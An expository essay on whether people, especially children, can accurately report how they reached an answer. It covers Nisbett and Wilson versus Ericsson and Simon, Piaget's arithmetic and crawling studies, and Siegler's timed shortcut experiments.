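# Whether people can report how they reached a judgement: evidence from children's limited access to their own reasoning

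## What a report about one's own thinking claims, and how it can be checked

In psychology, a self-report is what a person says about their own mind, such as what they believe, how they solved a problem, why they chose one thing over another, or how sure they are. Teachers rely on self-reports to find out how a pupil got an answer, and researchers use them in interviews and questionnaires. People now ask chatbots the same questions, and the term covers those replies too.

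Two papers set out the modern disagreement among psychologists about how far to trust people's reports of their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes and mostly supply a plausible account instead. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, answered that people report reliably on what they were attending to, if they are asked for exactly that and soon enough. Children make a good test because they often give correct answers well before they can describe how they reached them.

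In the 1920s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave small arithmetic problems to about fifty boys aged 7 to 10 and asked them how they had found their answers. In one problem from *Judgment and Reasoning*, one table is 4 metres long and a second is three times as long. Weng, aged 7, said the second table was 12 metres long. When Piaget asked how he had worked it out, Weng said he had added 2 and 2 and 2, "always 2". Piaget asked why he had chosen 2, and Weng answered, "So as to make 12."

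Weng's answer is right, but he cannot have reached it the way he describes. He says he picked 2 in order to reach 12, which would have required him to know the 12 before he started.

In this short conversation, Weng reports three things. The 12 is the product, his final answer. His statement that he added twos is a claim about the process, the steps that led to that answer. "So as to make 12" is a claim about a cause, since it purports to explain why he took 2 and no other number. Piaget did not ask Weng how sure he was, which would have been a fourth kind of report. It would have been easy to check by giving him fifty sums and counting how often he was right when he said he was sure.

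"Why" is ambiguous in such conversations. In Piaget's own example, somebody cycles the route of a 20-minute walk four times as fast. A person asked why they say the ride takes 5 minutes may answer "Because I divided 20 by 4", which describes what they did. They may also answer "A quarter of 20 is 5", which gives a logical reason that would be just as good if they had guessed.

### Products, processes and causes

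Nisbett and Wilson borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller. If you ask people for their mother's maiden name, it comes to them at once, but if you ask how they came up with it, they can only say that it just came. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson thought he could do better. He said he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which happened to be his mother's maiden name. But he had mistaken an intermediate result for the process, because his answer doesn't explain how he came up with his uncle's name.

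Nisbett and Wilson hold that people can report the contents of their minds but not the processes. Ericsson and Simon complained, fairly, that Nisbett and Wilson never define the line between the two. In a task with several steps, each step works on the product of the one before, so someone who can list the intermediate products reveals a great deal about the process. A person who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head holds in mind the 7, the 3 to carry and the first partial result, 315, and can mention any of them. An adult adding 3 and 4 retrieves the answer from memory, with no intermediate products to mention, so "I just knew it" is probably a complete report.

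Practice turns a task with reportable intermediate steps into one without them. Ericsson and Simon compare this change to compiling a computer program, after which the process typically runs about ten times faster and its intermediate results are no longer available. A child who is still learning a sum may therefore be able to report the steps, even if the parent asking about them could not do so for the same sum.

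Causes are harder to report than steps. If something caused a choice, the choice would have been different, or at least less likely, without it, and people cannot observe what they would have done in that case. Ericsson and Simon make this point about experiments that treat two groups differently and then ask people in one group why they behaved as they did. The correct answer depends on a comparison between the groups, which no participant has in memory.

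### When the question comes, and in what form

A person gives a concurrent report while doing the task, as in thinking aloud, and a retrospective report afterwards. The length of the delay before a retrospective report makes a large difference. In Ericsson and Simon's model, short-term memory holds what a person is attending to and has room for perhaps four familiar items. A person who answers immediately can draw on what is still there, but one who answers later has to retrieve it from long-term memory. Many passing thoughts are never stored there, because storing a new item takes 8 to 10 seconds of processing. Ericsson and Simon are most suspicious of questions such as "How did you do these?" at the end of a long series of problems. The answer has to be a generalisation, which a person can produce from common knowledge of how one ought to do such problems, without remembering any of them.

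Thinking aloud avoids the delay. Saying what is already passing through one's mind slows the work slightly but, on their reading of the experiments, doesn't otherwise change it. Having to explain one's thinking, however, can change it. In one experiment they review, 13- to 17-year-olds who had to say aloud how the figures in a reasoning test were alike or different scored better, and took longer, than others who said the same thing silently to themselves.

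The wording of the question also affects how strong the evidence is. Suppose a child who has just finished a jigsaw is asked, "Did you look for the corners first?" and says yes. That is weak evidence, because the question supplied the answer. The evidence is better if the child is asked, "Did you look for anything first?" and says, "The corners." It is better still if the child is simply asked to tell everything they remember and begins with hunting for corners, because it is harder to see where else the detail could have come from besides memory. Ericsson and Simon rank the three forms in this order. They add that when the questioner offers a fixed set of answers and none of them matches how the person was thinking, the replies don't reveal the mismatch.

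Open questions tend to miss what children know, particularly young children, because answering takes a lot of vocabulary. A child who says nothing may still know the answer. A forced choice lets a child with few words answer, but with two options, a child who doesn't know will be right about half the time, so a correct answer may be only a guess.

### How a report can go wrong

Suppose that someone gives a false account of their thinking, or none at all. At least six things could have happened.

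- The process was never available to them. Nobody can say which features they used to recognise a friend's face, because recognition leaves only its result behind. A better question will not help.
- It was available and they did not notice it. Morris (2021), in *Invisible gorillas in the mind*, calls this internal inattentional blindness, after the viewers who are so busy counting basketball passes that they miss a person in a gorilla suit. If this is the trouble, training might cure it.
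- They noticed it and forgot. A few seconds of repeatedly subtracting 7 from a number can wipe out what a person was just holding in mind. Here the remedy is to ask sooner.
- They lack the words, or the concept. One of Piaget's boys, Spie, aged 9, had to work out a 50-minute journey at five times the speed and said 25 minutes. "I can't explain, but I know how to count," he told the questioner. Piaget thought that he had simply halved the 50. A child in this position may be able to show what he did.
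- They say what the questioner seems to want. Piaget noticed that some children took "How did you find that?" for a school exercise and recited additions. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who had learned to tell from the patterns on display whether he was about to win or lose at a wheel of fortune. Asked how the patterns differed, he said that he did not know. The experimenters pressed him, and he came up with a description that did not fit the patterns.
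- They infer a plausible story. Nisbett and Wilson imagine asking a man why he enjoyed a party. He says that he liked the people there. They suspect that he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, checked that his worst enemies were not in the room, and answered accordingly.

These can overlap. The boy at the wheel of fortune may have been obliging the adults, or making an honest guess, or both.

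The result is usually called confabulation if the speaker believes it. Confabulation is a false or groundless account of one's own reasons or thinking that, unlike a lie, is sincere. A groundless account can still be true. The man may really have enjoyed the party because of the people, but have said so only because that is the usual reason. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, Nisbett and Wilson concluded that reports on mental processes are confabulated. That is a fair summary if "confabulated" means "groundless", but not if it means "false", because they expected people to name the true cause quite often.

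The transcript alone cannot show which of the six happened to Weng. He may have recalled 12 from memory and had no steps to describe. He may have added 4 and 4 and 4 and lost track of it, or been unable to put "three times" into words, or taken the question as a request for some sum that makes 12. Piaget's reading is that he started from the result and invented a route to it. He may even have split each 4 into two 2s, which is a valid way to get 12, and only his answer to "why 2?" made no sense. Each explanation predicts something different. If he had forgotten, thinking aloud would have helped. If he was trying to please, it would have helped to tell him that "I don't know" was a fine answer. This child's wrong report doesn't establish that he has no access to his own thinking unless the other explanations are ruled out.

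### Checking a report against something else

Asking Weng more questions would only have produced more reports. To test a report, an investigator needs an independent measure, meaning evidence about the process that does not depend on what the person says. Karl Lashley, a critic of introspection whom Ericsson and Simon quote, used a surveying metaphor to make this point in 1923, writing that introspection may make the preliminary survey, but "the chain and transit of objective measurement" must follow.

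How a report can be checked depends on what it is about. A report of the steps someone took might be compared with how long they took to answer, where they looked or what their hands were doing. A report of a past belief can be checked if the experimenter created the belief and so knows what it was. To check a report of a cause, the experimenter can secretly change one thing for half of the participants and see whether their choices shift. A report of certainty is the simplest to check, because it can be compared with whether the answers were right.

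Comparing people's reports with their performance can also mislead if lucky guesses count as knowledge. In a study by Verplanck and Oskamp, people sorted picture cards into two piles and stated on every trial the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put about 72% of the cards in the right pile but stated a workable rule on only 48% of trials. Guessing accounts for this gap, because a person with no idea of the rule still gets about half the cards right. If people knew where the card belonged on a share *k* of trials and guessed on the rest, they would sort correctly on *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of them. Setting that equal to 0.718 gives *k* = 0.436, so they knew the answer on about 44% of trials, slightly fewer than the trials on which they stated a workable rule. This correction, which Ericsson and Simon take from a reanalysis by Dulany and O'Connell,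 leaves no hidden knowledge that the reports could have missed.

### The outside observer

A report can pass such a test even if the person did not reach it by observing their own thinking. A driver who says "I stopped because the light turned red" is almost certainly right, but a stranger on the pavement could give the same explanation and be just as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation and the response. This comparison is meant to detect privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mind that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

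In an invented example, 100 children work out 8 + 5 while microphones at their desks pick up any counting under the breath. Assume the recordings correctly show that 60 children counted up and 40 knew the answer by heart. Each child then says which method they used, and 78 are right. Coin tosses would have been right about 50 times, so the children seem to know how they reached the answer.

Now bring in an observer who knows only the sum and the children's age. She says "counted" every time and scores 60. A second observer watches a silent film of each child, sees who answered at once and who took several seconds, and scores 78. The children did no better than he did. They may have looked inward, or they may have noticed that the answer took a while and concluded that they must have been counting, just as he did. The 78 cannot tell these apart. Had the children scored 90, the extra 12 would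 need a source that the film does not contain. (With a hundred children, chance alone moves the gap between two such scores by about 5 points either way, so a lead of 2 or 3 would mean nothing.)

Compared with the first observer's result, the figure of 78 would have looked like privileged access. But the children could see how long they took, so a fair comparison needs an observer who can see that too.

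A tie between the children and the observers does not show that the children lack access to their own thinking. If all hundred children had counted, anyone could have scored 100 by saying so, and no child could have done better, however clearly they knew their own thinking. The comparison only works on tasks that people do in different ways. Ericsson and Simon also argue that when observers can answer a question without any memory of the process, participants can answer it the same way, and may well do so because it is less work than remembering. Their answers would then match the observers' even if they could have remembered the process.

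People can sometimes pass the test. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then said how they believed they had chosen. The researchers used a computational model to infer each person's decision process from their choices, then scored the reports against that process. Accuracy varied a lot from person to person, but it was often high, and it was higher than that of informed third-party observers.

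Nisbett and Wilson anticipated results of this kind, pointing out that a person knows many private facts that an observer lacks, such as what they were paying attention to, what they intended, and how they have reacted to similar things before. These facts can make the person more accurate than the observer even if both work out the cause of the behaviour in the same way. Greater accuracy therefore shows that the person is drawing on something private, but not whether they have access to the process itself or only better evidence for a guess.

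## Schoolchildren explaining how they did a sum and how they crawled

Piaget's study of children's self-reports grew out of research he and a colleague, Marcelle Roud, were doing on how boys understand numbers. The boys' answers were often wrong, and the adults could not tell how they had reached them, so they asked each boy for his steps. The replies were so fanciful that Piaget examined them in their own right in "How the Child Reasons", a chapter of *Judgment and Reasoning*. He thought small sums suited this purpose because the child needs few words to explain them ("I added that" will do) and an adult can see from the answer which operations the child went through.

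Much of the study depends on that last claim. For nearly all of the boys, the only evidence of what they really did is Piaget's guess based on their answers.

### Answers that come before their own working

Piaget told several boys that it takes 50 minutes to walk to Carouge, near Geneva, and that a bicycle is five times as fast. Mey, aged 9, said the ride would take 35 minutes, and maintained that he had found this by telling himself that 5 times 7 is 35. But the problem contains no 7, and the obvious way to get one is to divide 35 by 5, so Mey seems to have had his answer before he did the sum.

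Gath, aged 7, got an easier version right. He said that if the walk takes 20 minutes and the bicycle is twice as fast, the ride takes 10. He explained that he had taken away 10. That does leave 10, but he would have had to know half of 20 to know how much to take away. When Piaget asked why he had chosen 10, he said, "To find out."

Piaget thought that these boys, like Weng, had worked backwards from the result and invented a way of reaching it. He compared them to an adult fiddling with a puzzle box, who notices each success and failure but cannot say afterwards which movements opened it.

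Piaget did not accept every odd reply as evidence, because a boy might have misunderstood the question. Gath's replies improved with practice, which suggests misunderstanding was part of his difficulty. Piaget therefore looked for boys who were plainly fooling themselves, and gave two examples.

Bis, aged 9, had to say how many little boats at 3 francs each he could buy with 18 francs. He said 6, and explained, "I did 3 times, I did 6 times 3." Piaget objected that this explanation starts from the result, and that Bis had really divided 18 by 3. But many people do that division by remembering that six threes are eighteen, and for them "6 times 3" is an accurate report. After a long discussion Bis said that he had looked "to see how much it would be to go up to 18". This sounds like counting up in threes, which also gives 6. Piaget recorded no times, though they might have helped to show whether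 Bis counted or remembered, since counting takes longer. Later researchers timed children's sums for that reason.

Piaget also had no fixed list of questions. Ginsburg and Opper (1988) defend his flexible questioning in *The Years 2 through 11*, an account of his later work, because it lets the adult rephrase what a child has not understood. The drawback in Bis's case is that nobody can tell whether the long discussion uncovered his method or led him to one.

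The other example, Bon, is better evidence because the adults heard him working out the answer. Bon, also 9, had to find three-quarters of 16 matches. He muttered that a quarter of 16 is 4 and that 3 times 4 is 12, and handed over 12 matches. When the adults asked how he had found 12, he said that 4 times 3 is 12, that it takes 4 more to get to 16, and that he had taken 4 and given back the rest.

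In the muttered version, Bon divided 16 into quarters to get 4, then used the 4 to get 12. In his later account, he got the 4 by taking 12 from 16. He cannot have worked it out that way, because he needed the 4 to get the 12. He had the words for the real steps, since he had just used them, and he must have been attending to them. He may have forgotten them while he was counting out matches. His last remark may also have accurately described what his hands did, since the quickest way to give someone 12 matches out of 16 is to hold back 4. If so, he was confusing how he had done the sum with how he had handled the matches.

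Piaget quotes no other boy whom he had overheard. Elsewhere he judged the reports strictly, against his own guess at how the child had done the sum. For example, he counts Bel and Tiec, both aged 9, among the children who could not explain what they had done. Bel said that the ride to Carouge would take 45 minutes, and that he had started from 50 minus 5. That is the wrong sum, but it does give 45. Tiec gave the right answer, 10, and said that a fifth of 5 is 1 and that he had then added a 0, which is a valid way to divide 50 by 5.

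Piaget had to make two guesses about how Weng, the boy who added twos, reached one of his answers. He gave Weng 12 matches and asked for a pile three times as small, and Weng, after some fumbling, made a pile of 10. Piaget supposes that Weng subtracted 3 from 12 and got the subtraction wrong. Weng said that he had added 4 and 4 and 2. He would have said the same if he had picked up the matches in bunches of 4, 4 and 2.

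In most of these cases an onlooker's guess, Piaget's own, is the answer key, so the boys could not have passed the outside-observer comparison.

Piaget sorted the children's answers into three stages. In the first, the child answers an easy question at once and cannot say how. In the second, he has to search for the answer but still cannot describe the search. In the third, he can look back over all of his reasoning. According to Piaget, children do not introspect at all until about 7, and from 7 or 8 to 11 or 12 they make a steady effort to become aware of their own thinking. The boys in this study were between 7 and 10, so it cannot have supplied the evidence for children younger than 7 or older than 10.

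Piaget also found what he called "first-rate introspection" from age 7. Ober, aged 8, first gave 25 minutes for the ride to Carouge and then 45. In a rather tangled explanation, he mentioned both halving 50, which gives 25, and taking away 5, which gives 45. Piaget declined to give statistics because he thought the types were not distinct enough, so we cannot tell how many of the fifty boys were like Ober and how many like Mey.

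### Claparède's law

Piaget explained the failures with what another Swiss psychologist, Édouard Claparède, called the law of conscious realisation. According to this law, people become aware of how they are dealing with something when their automatic way of doing so fails and they have to find another.

Piaget illustrates this with a child who can say how a bee differs from a fly but not how the two are alike. The child automatically reacts to bees as he has learned to react to flies, so he has no reason to notice the likeness. When he discovers that people call some yellow flies "bees", he has to react differently to them, and so he becomes aware of the difference.

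This would explain why Weng could not account for his 12, which came to him easily. It also implies that a child should describe a sum better when he finds it difficult. Ober, who changed his answer halfway, fits this, but in Piaget's middle stage the child struggles for the answer and still cannot say how he found it.

Piaget adds that obstacles usually come from the outside world, so they draw the child's attention to the matches or the bicycle and away from his own thinking. He also believed that young children think mostly for their own purposes and assume they are right. They have to look for their reasons only when other people argue with them, which gets them into the habit of watching themselves think.

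Both points are plausible, but with them added the theory can explain bad reports of easy and hard sums equally well. A better test, which Piaget did not carry out systematically, would have been to give each boy some sums he found easy and some he found hard, and compare the boy's reports.

He argued that children cannot justify an answer logically until they can observe their own thinking. As evidence, he pointed out that the boys who described their steps badly also gave absurd justifications, while Ober and Mour did better at both. But a boy who is simply good at putting things into words would also do well at both.

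### Watching children crawl

In the late 1960s Piaget returned to the question with tasks in which anyone can see what the child does. *The Grasp of Consciousness* (Piaget, 1976) reports experiments in which children from the age of 4 to adolescence did things like play tiddlywinks or build a ramp for a toy car, then explained how they had done them. Piaget wanted to know whether people are immediately aware of their own actions or have to build up that awareness. If it is immediate, even a small child should be able to describe an action they have just carried out successfully.

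Ducret (2000), in *Jean Piaget 1968-1979*, describes the crawling experiment. The experimenter asked the child to walk on all fours and then say how he had done it. Next the child gave instructions for the experimenter or a doll to crawl the same way. Finally the child had to crawl again, following his own description. The experimenter could also stop him partway and ask which movement he had just made.

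Stopping the child leaves him hardly any time to forget, and the instructions to the doll give him a second way to express himself. Above all, observers don't have to guess at the right answer. Crawlers normally move a hand together with the opposite knee. If a child says that both hands go forward and then both knees, anyone in the room can see that he did not crawl that way.

Children aged about 4 to 6 crawled without difficulty, but their descriptions had little to do with how they moved. Those aged about 7 to 10 described their movements correctly. Ducret says adults had some trouble too, especially those with a logical rather than a physical turn of mind. He warns that all the ages in this research are very approximate.

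Some of the 5- and 6-year-olds described their crawl incorrectly, then changed how they crawled to match the description. Piaget comments that the description is shaping the later action, so this is not awareness of the earlier one. An experimenter who saw only the second crawl would have wrongly marked the description as correct.

The crawling results are therefore much firmer than those for the sums, but they concern a different kind of process. Nobody decides on the order in which they move their limbs, and people can crawl without ever thinking about it. The young children's mistakes do not show that they would misreport a step in an argument they had thought about. The adults' difficulty supports this, since it shows that someone can reason very well and still be unable to say how they crawl.

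A 7-year-old who gets the order right may have felt which limb moved, watched his own hands, or worked out which order would keep him from falling over. An onlooker could also have watched his hands or worked out the order. Piaget's own explanation is that children at this age become able to go back over their actions and draw inferences about them. On that account, the correct description comes partly from reasoning.

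### Hitting the box

In another experiment, children swung a ball on a string in a circle on the floor and let go so that it would hit a box. If the child stands at 6 o'clock on the circle and the box is at 12, he has to let go at about 9 o'clock when the ball is going clockwise, or at about 3 when it is going the other way, because a released ball carries on in a straight line in the direction it was already moving. At 9 o'clock on a clockwise turn, the ball is moving towards the far side, where the box is. If he let go at 12 o'clock, it would go off to the right.

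According to Ducret, children of 4 or 5 could already hit the box by trial and error. They thought that they had to stand facing the box and that the ball had to start from where they stood. At 7 or 8, children said that they had released the ball at 12 o'clock, the point nearest the box. A ball released there would have missed, so children who hit the box must have described their throw wrongly. At about 9, they made the same mistake at first but corrected it, although they still drew the ball's path with a curve or a bend. Children did not give the right release point from the outset until they were 11 or 12.

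Some of the 7- and 8-year-olds also said, correctly, that a ball flies off in the direction it is moving, but they still placed the release at 12 o'clock. Piaget thought that their ideas about how things move were making them disregard what was in front of them. Some of the 4- and 5-year-olds had described it correctly, because the problem of aiming had not yet occurred to them. The older children's reports were worse in this respect. They seem to have told the experimenter where a ball ought to start to reach a box, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson think adults do when they explain their own behaviour.

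The release takes only an instant, though, and a child aiming at a box is probably looking at the box. He may never have seen where the ball was when he let go. In that case he had nothing to remember and could only make a plausible guess.

A trick with a ping-pong ball helps show what kind of failure this is. If you press down on the back of the ball so that it shoots forward while spinning backwards, it slows and then returns to you. The youngest children who managed this said nothing about pressing or pushing, though one might mime the movement and say, "I did it like this." By about 7, children knew they were pulling their fingers back, but they insisted that the ball rolled forwards on its way out, although it was already spinning backwards. When the experimenters used a half-black, half-white ball to make the spin easier to see, some children corrected themselves, but they could not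 apply the discovery to a plain white ball.

These children misreported what a ball did in plain view much as they misreported what their own hands did. A lack of access to their own minds cannot fully explain these errors, because watching a ball requires no such access. Piaget similarly concluded that people need the right concepts to observe their own actions, just as they do to observe the outside world. His later experiments are therefore good evidence that children can do things they cannot yet conceptualise, but weaker evidence about introspection.

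Piaget concluded from the research that action is a kind of knowledge in its own right, a know-how, and that awareness of it nearly always lags well behind (translated by von Glasersfeld, 1991, in *Abstraction, Re-Presentation, and Reflection*). Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who worked with Piaget in the 1970s, later developed a theory of how children become able to report such know-how.

### Putting cards in order

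One experiment in Piaget's book comes closer to reasoning, though its steps are also visible. The child arranges cards or toy barrels by size and explains how he is doing it. Ginsburg and Opper describe a 6-year-old whom Piaget calls Sto. On his first attempt, Sto put the smallest cards in the middle. Before his second, he said he would put down the big one, then another big one, then another, then "the middle-size one", then "the smaller middle-size one" three times. He then produced a good series, with one mistake that he easily corrected. On later attempts, he again produced good series but described his method poorly. Other children systematically searched for the smallest remaining card each time, but said only that they had taken a small one and then another small one.

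Piaget concluded that children can think effectively before they are aware of how they think. Ginsburg and Opper accept the distinction but object to the evidence for it. They argue that the procedure is hard to describe in words, and that the child, Sto, may have understood it well without being able to express it. Piaget defined "consciousness" as the ability to give a coherent verbal account, so a child who lacked only the words would count as unaware. The objection carries some weight because Piaget had made a similar one about his own early methods, which he came to think relied too heavily on language. He changed them so that children could answer by handling objects.

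Sto's description, unlike Bon's, was accurate but incomplete. He said that the big cards would come first and the smaller ones later, and they did, but he left out the rule for choosing the next card. An incomplete report is poor evidence that someone is unaware of the rest, particularly in a 6-year-old. A fairer test would have been to show him a puppet doing the task, sometimes by his method and sometimes by picking cards at random, and ask him which way was his.

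## Children whose speed and gestures show a method they do not report

Piaget mostly had to guess how the boys he interviewed had reached their answers. Timing children gives better evidence, because some methods take longer than others. One way to add 3 and 6 is to start at 6 and count up three, saying "7, 8, 9". A child who does 5 + 6 the same way needs five counts and should take longer.

From the early 1970s, most psychologists believed that first and second graders, aged about 6 to 8, did all their small sums by counting up from the larger number. If so, the time they took should rise in a straight line with the smaller number, since that is how many counts they need. Average times did rise that way in Europe and North America, in both ordinary and special schools.

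In 1987 the American psychologist Robert Siegler published a study in which he timed young children's sums and asked how they had done each one. Siegler explains in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* that the average times formed the usual straight line, but the children said they had counted up from the larger number on only 36% of the sums. On the rest they named one of four other methods, such as counting from one or remembering the answer. Most children named at least three methods.

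Siegler checked the children's reports by sorting their solution times according to the method they said they had used. When children said they had counted up from the larger number, the size of the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variation in times, a closer fit than in the data as a whole or in earlier studies. When they named another method, it always accounted for less than 40%. If the children had been naming methods at random, the fit would have been about the same whichever method they named.

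An invented example shows how the averages could mislead. Suppose children count up from the larger number on 36% of sums, taking 2 seconds plus 1 second per count, and take 3 seconds on every other sum, whatever the numbers. The average time is then 2.64 seconds plus 0.36 seconds for each unit of the smaller number. Plotted against the smaller number, the average times form a perfectly straight line, even though the children did not count up on most of the sums.

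The psychologists who trusted the averages were in much the same position as Nisbett and Wilson's outside observer. They knew the sum, the child's age and what children of that age typically do, and they would have guessed every time that the child counted up from the larger number. If the children's reports are right, that guess is wrong on nearly two-thirds of the sums. The children clearly knew something the psychologists did not, but some of it may have been what their own fingers and lips were doing, which anyone in the room could have seen.

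Sorting the times supports the reports as a group, but the times could still fit if a few reports were false. Siegler found some false reports when he and a graduate student, Eric Jenkins, gave 4- and 5-year-olds seven sums a session for about 30 sessions. At the start, none of the children counted up from the larger number, but most discovered this method during the study. Some saw that it was an improvement, and Siegler and Araya (2005), in *A Computational Model of Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discovery*, mention children who praised themselves with the words "smart answer". Others said they had counted from one, although they had audibly started at the larger number.

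Researchers still ask children how they did each sum, but many go by what they saw if the child's answer contradicts it. Both *The influence of home environmental factors on kindergarten children's addition strategy use* and *Unpacking associations among children's spatial skills, mathematics, and arithmetic strategies* record a child as having counted if she counts on her fingers and then says she just knew the answer. The rule is sensible, but it only helps when the method is visible, so it cannot identify a child who no longer calculates but says she does.

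### A sum that takes three seconds or twelve

Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, used a kind of problem in which solution times can reveal a method the child does not report. The problems have the form A + B − B, such as 18 + 16 − 16. A child can add 16 to 18 and then subtract it again, or notice that the two 16s cancel and just say 18. Second graders need about a second for each count, so adding and subtracting is slow, while the shortcut takes no arithmetic.

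The time a child took on one of these sums is a good guide to the method used, although the time taken on a single sum usually is not. According to Siegler and Araya, 92% of the times were either at most 4 seconds or at least 8 seconds, with roughly half in each group.

Siegler and Stern tested 39 German second graders and dropped the 8 who already used the shortcut. The other 31 took part in eight weekly sessions, counting that test as the first. Siegler (2006) describes the schedule in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*. In the first session, each child did 10 sums that the shortcut could solve and 10 ordinary sums, of the form A + B − C, that it could not solve. The researchers then randomly assigned the children to two conditions. In sessions 2, 3, 4 and 6, children in the "blocked" condition got 20 shortcut sums, and those in the "mixed" condition got 10 of each kind.

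Sessions 5 and 7 were the same for everyone, with 10 sums of each kind. The last session introduced new forms, such as A − B + B, where the shortcut still works, and A + B + B, where it does not. After each sum, the children said how they had solved it.

Siegler and Stern classified each sum by comparing the child's report with the time the child took and any working they could see or hear.

| | Child says they added and subtracted | Child says they used the shortcut |
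|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds or less, no sign of calculating | Unreported shortcut | Reported shortcut |
| Longer | Calculation | Late shortcut: the child starts adding, then gives the first number |

In a fifth pattern, the child added the first two numbers, usually on the fingers, then put all the fingers down at once and gave the first number. The 2006 paper counts times of 8 seconds or more as calculation, while Siegler and Araya count anything over 4 seconds. The difference hardly matters, because only 8% of the times fell between the two limits.

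The researchers saw children calculating on 80% of the sums in the calculation category and on none of the shortcuts. The gap in the times is better evidence than the zero, because under the 2006 version of the rules a sum with visible calculating could not count as a shortcut. If the fast answers had come from children who were merely quick at adding, many more answers should have taken 5, 6 or 7 seconds.

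### The shortcut comes before the report

Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they first reported it. They averaged 12 seconds on the three sums before their first unreported shortcut and 2.7 seconds on the shortcut itself. Part of that drop was guaranteed, because an answer could count as an unreported shortcut only if it came within 4 seconds. But this rule did not guarantee that times would stay between 2 and 3 seconds on later shortcuts, as they did. The children also got no faster when they began to report the shortcut, which suggests that they had already changed their method.

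Children in the blocked condition used the shortcut without reporting it 80% of the time on the three sums just before they first reported it, compared with 9% of the time over the whole study. These unreported uses came in a run that ended when the child began to describe the method correctly, whereas careless slips in reporting would have been spread more evenly.

A week later, most of these children had gone back to calculating. Fewer than 35% of them used the shortcut on any of the first four sums of the next session, but more than 90% were using it again by the last. Most of them once again used the shortcut without reporting it just before they reported it.

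Siegler calls the discovery an insight, but that may be too generous. In the last session, children from the blocked condition used the shortcut on 65% of the new sums where it works and 66% of those where it doesn't. Over four sessions, they had done 80 sums in which the answer was always the first number, and some may have learned only to say the first number. Children from the mixed condition were a little more selective, using the shortcut on 38% and 28% of these sums respectively. Whether the children had an insight or just learned to say the first number, "I added and subtracted" was a wrong description of what they had done. A child who had only learned to say the first number could have reported doing that.

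Most reports fit the solution times. In the blocked condition, 9% of the sums were unreported shortcuts and 3% were late shortcuts, so reports conflicted with the times on about 12%. In the mixed condition, the figures were 3% and 9%, which gives the same total. The reports on the late shortcuts were hardly false, since the child did get the answer from the shortcut and left out only the false start. On the unreported shortcuts, however, the solution time showed more about the child's method than the child's report did.

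### A formula for when a method becomes reportable

Siegler and Araya wrote a computer program, SCADS*, to reproduce these results. It is an extended version of SCADS (Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation). The program starts with a routine for adding and subtracting from left to right and the rule that any number minus itself is 0. With practice, the routine takes up less of the program's limited processing capacity, which leaves enough for the program to interrupt the routine before it finishes.

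The first interruptions come after the program has added A and B, and the result resembles a child putting down all her fingers at once. The interruptions then come earlier, until the program uses the shortcut of comparing the last two numbers before doing any arithmetic.

A separate calculation determines whether the program can report its method. It multiplies *t*, the time taken by the longest single operation in the method, by *n*, the number of times it has used the method. It can report the method if

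*t* × *n* > *θ*,

where *θ* is a threshold that varies at random from one sum to the next. (The 2006 paper describes *t* as the average time for the whole method.)

Suppose adding takes 6 seconds, comparing two numbers takes half a second, and the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 3. Calculation scores 6 on its first use, so the program can report it from the start. The shortcut scores 0.5 on its first use and gains 0.5 with each further use. Its score is too low on the first two uses, then has a 25% chance of being above the threshold on the third, 50% on the fourth and 75% on the fifth. From the sixth use on, the program can always report it.

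Siegler and Araya ran the program 50 times, with slightly different settings to stand for different children, and it found the shortcut every time. In the blocked condition, it used the shortcut without reporting it on almost 60% of the three sums before its first reported use, compared with 80% for the children. It also skipped the unreported stage in 30% of runs, more often than the children did, perhaps because the threshold sometimes fell too low.

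The match is not strong evidence for the formula, because Siegler and Araya designed the program to reproduce these findings, including the delay. They reasoned that longer operations are easier to describe and that repetition makes any method easier to describe. The idea about longer operations fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report what they have been attending to, but the idea about repetition seems to conflict with Ericsson and Simon's claim that practice makes steps unreportable. Both claims about practice could be true if a few repetitions help a child to notice a method and thousands make it automatic. The formula would then cover only the early stage of practice, because in the program a method can only become more reportable with use, as long as *t* does not shrink as fast as *n* grows.

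The formula also does not explain why the children said that they had added and subtracted. It explains why a child might be unable to report the shortcut, but such a child could have said "I don't know" or "it just came to me". These children had truthfully reported adding and subtracting on many earlier sums, and the plus and minus signs were in front of them. They may have repeated their usual answer, or inferred their method from the look of the sum. If so, their reports came from the kind of plausible inference that Nisbett and Wilson describe, and SCADS* has no component that makes such inferences.

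### Other reasons to say "I added"

A child might also know that she used a shortcut but not say so. Teachers usually want pupils to work sums out, so she may suspect that skipping the work is cheating. Or she may be unable to put what she did into words.

*Unconscious Insights*, a short account of the experiment, answers the second of these objections by noting that 80% of the children reported the shortcut within five sums of first using it. According to Siegler and Stern's abstract, this figure covers only the children who were given shortcut sums every time. They were about half of the 31, so the 80% is roughly a dozen children. Siegler and Araya answer both objections by asking why the same children would almost invariably report the shortcut three to five sums later if they had been inarticulate or embarrassed.

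This is good evidence that the children did not just lack the words, since they are unlikely to have learned new ones in the space of a few sums, and the shortcut is not hard to describe. The second week is even better evidence, because most of the children who had described the shortcut in one session used it again in the next without reporting it at first, even though they certainly had the words by then.

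It is weaker evidence against the idea that the children were holding back. A child who is unsure whether the shortcut is allowed might try it quietly, see that nothing bad happens, and admit it after three or four sums. That would produce the same delay. The second week is also evidence against this idea, because the child had already admitted using the shortcut once, but a 7-year-old may become cautious again within a week. A better test would tell half of the children at the start that any way of getting the answer is fine, even if they do no working out. If those children reported the shortcut from its first use and the others did not, the others had probably been holding back.

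Some reports that seemed wrong may have been correct but badly phrased. "I added 16 and took it away again" describes calculating, but it also explains why the shortcut works. Piaget found the same ambiguity in the word "why", which a child may answer with either the steps or the logic. A child who says this after 2.7 seconds may mean that the two 16s cancel, and a few sums later she may say so more clearly. How much this matters depends on the children's exact words.

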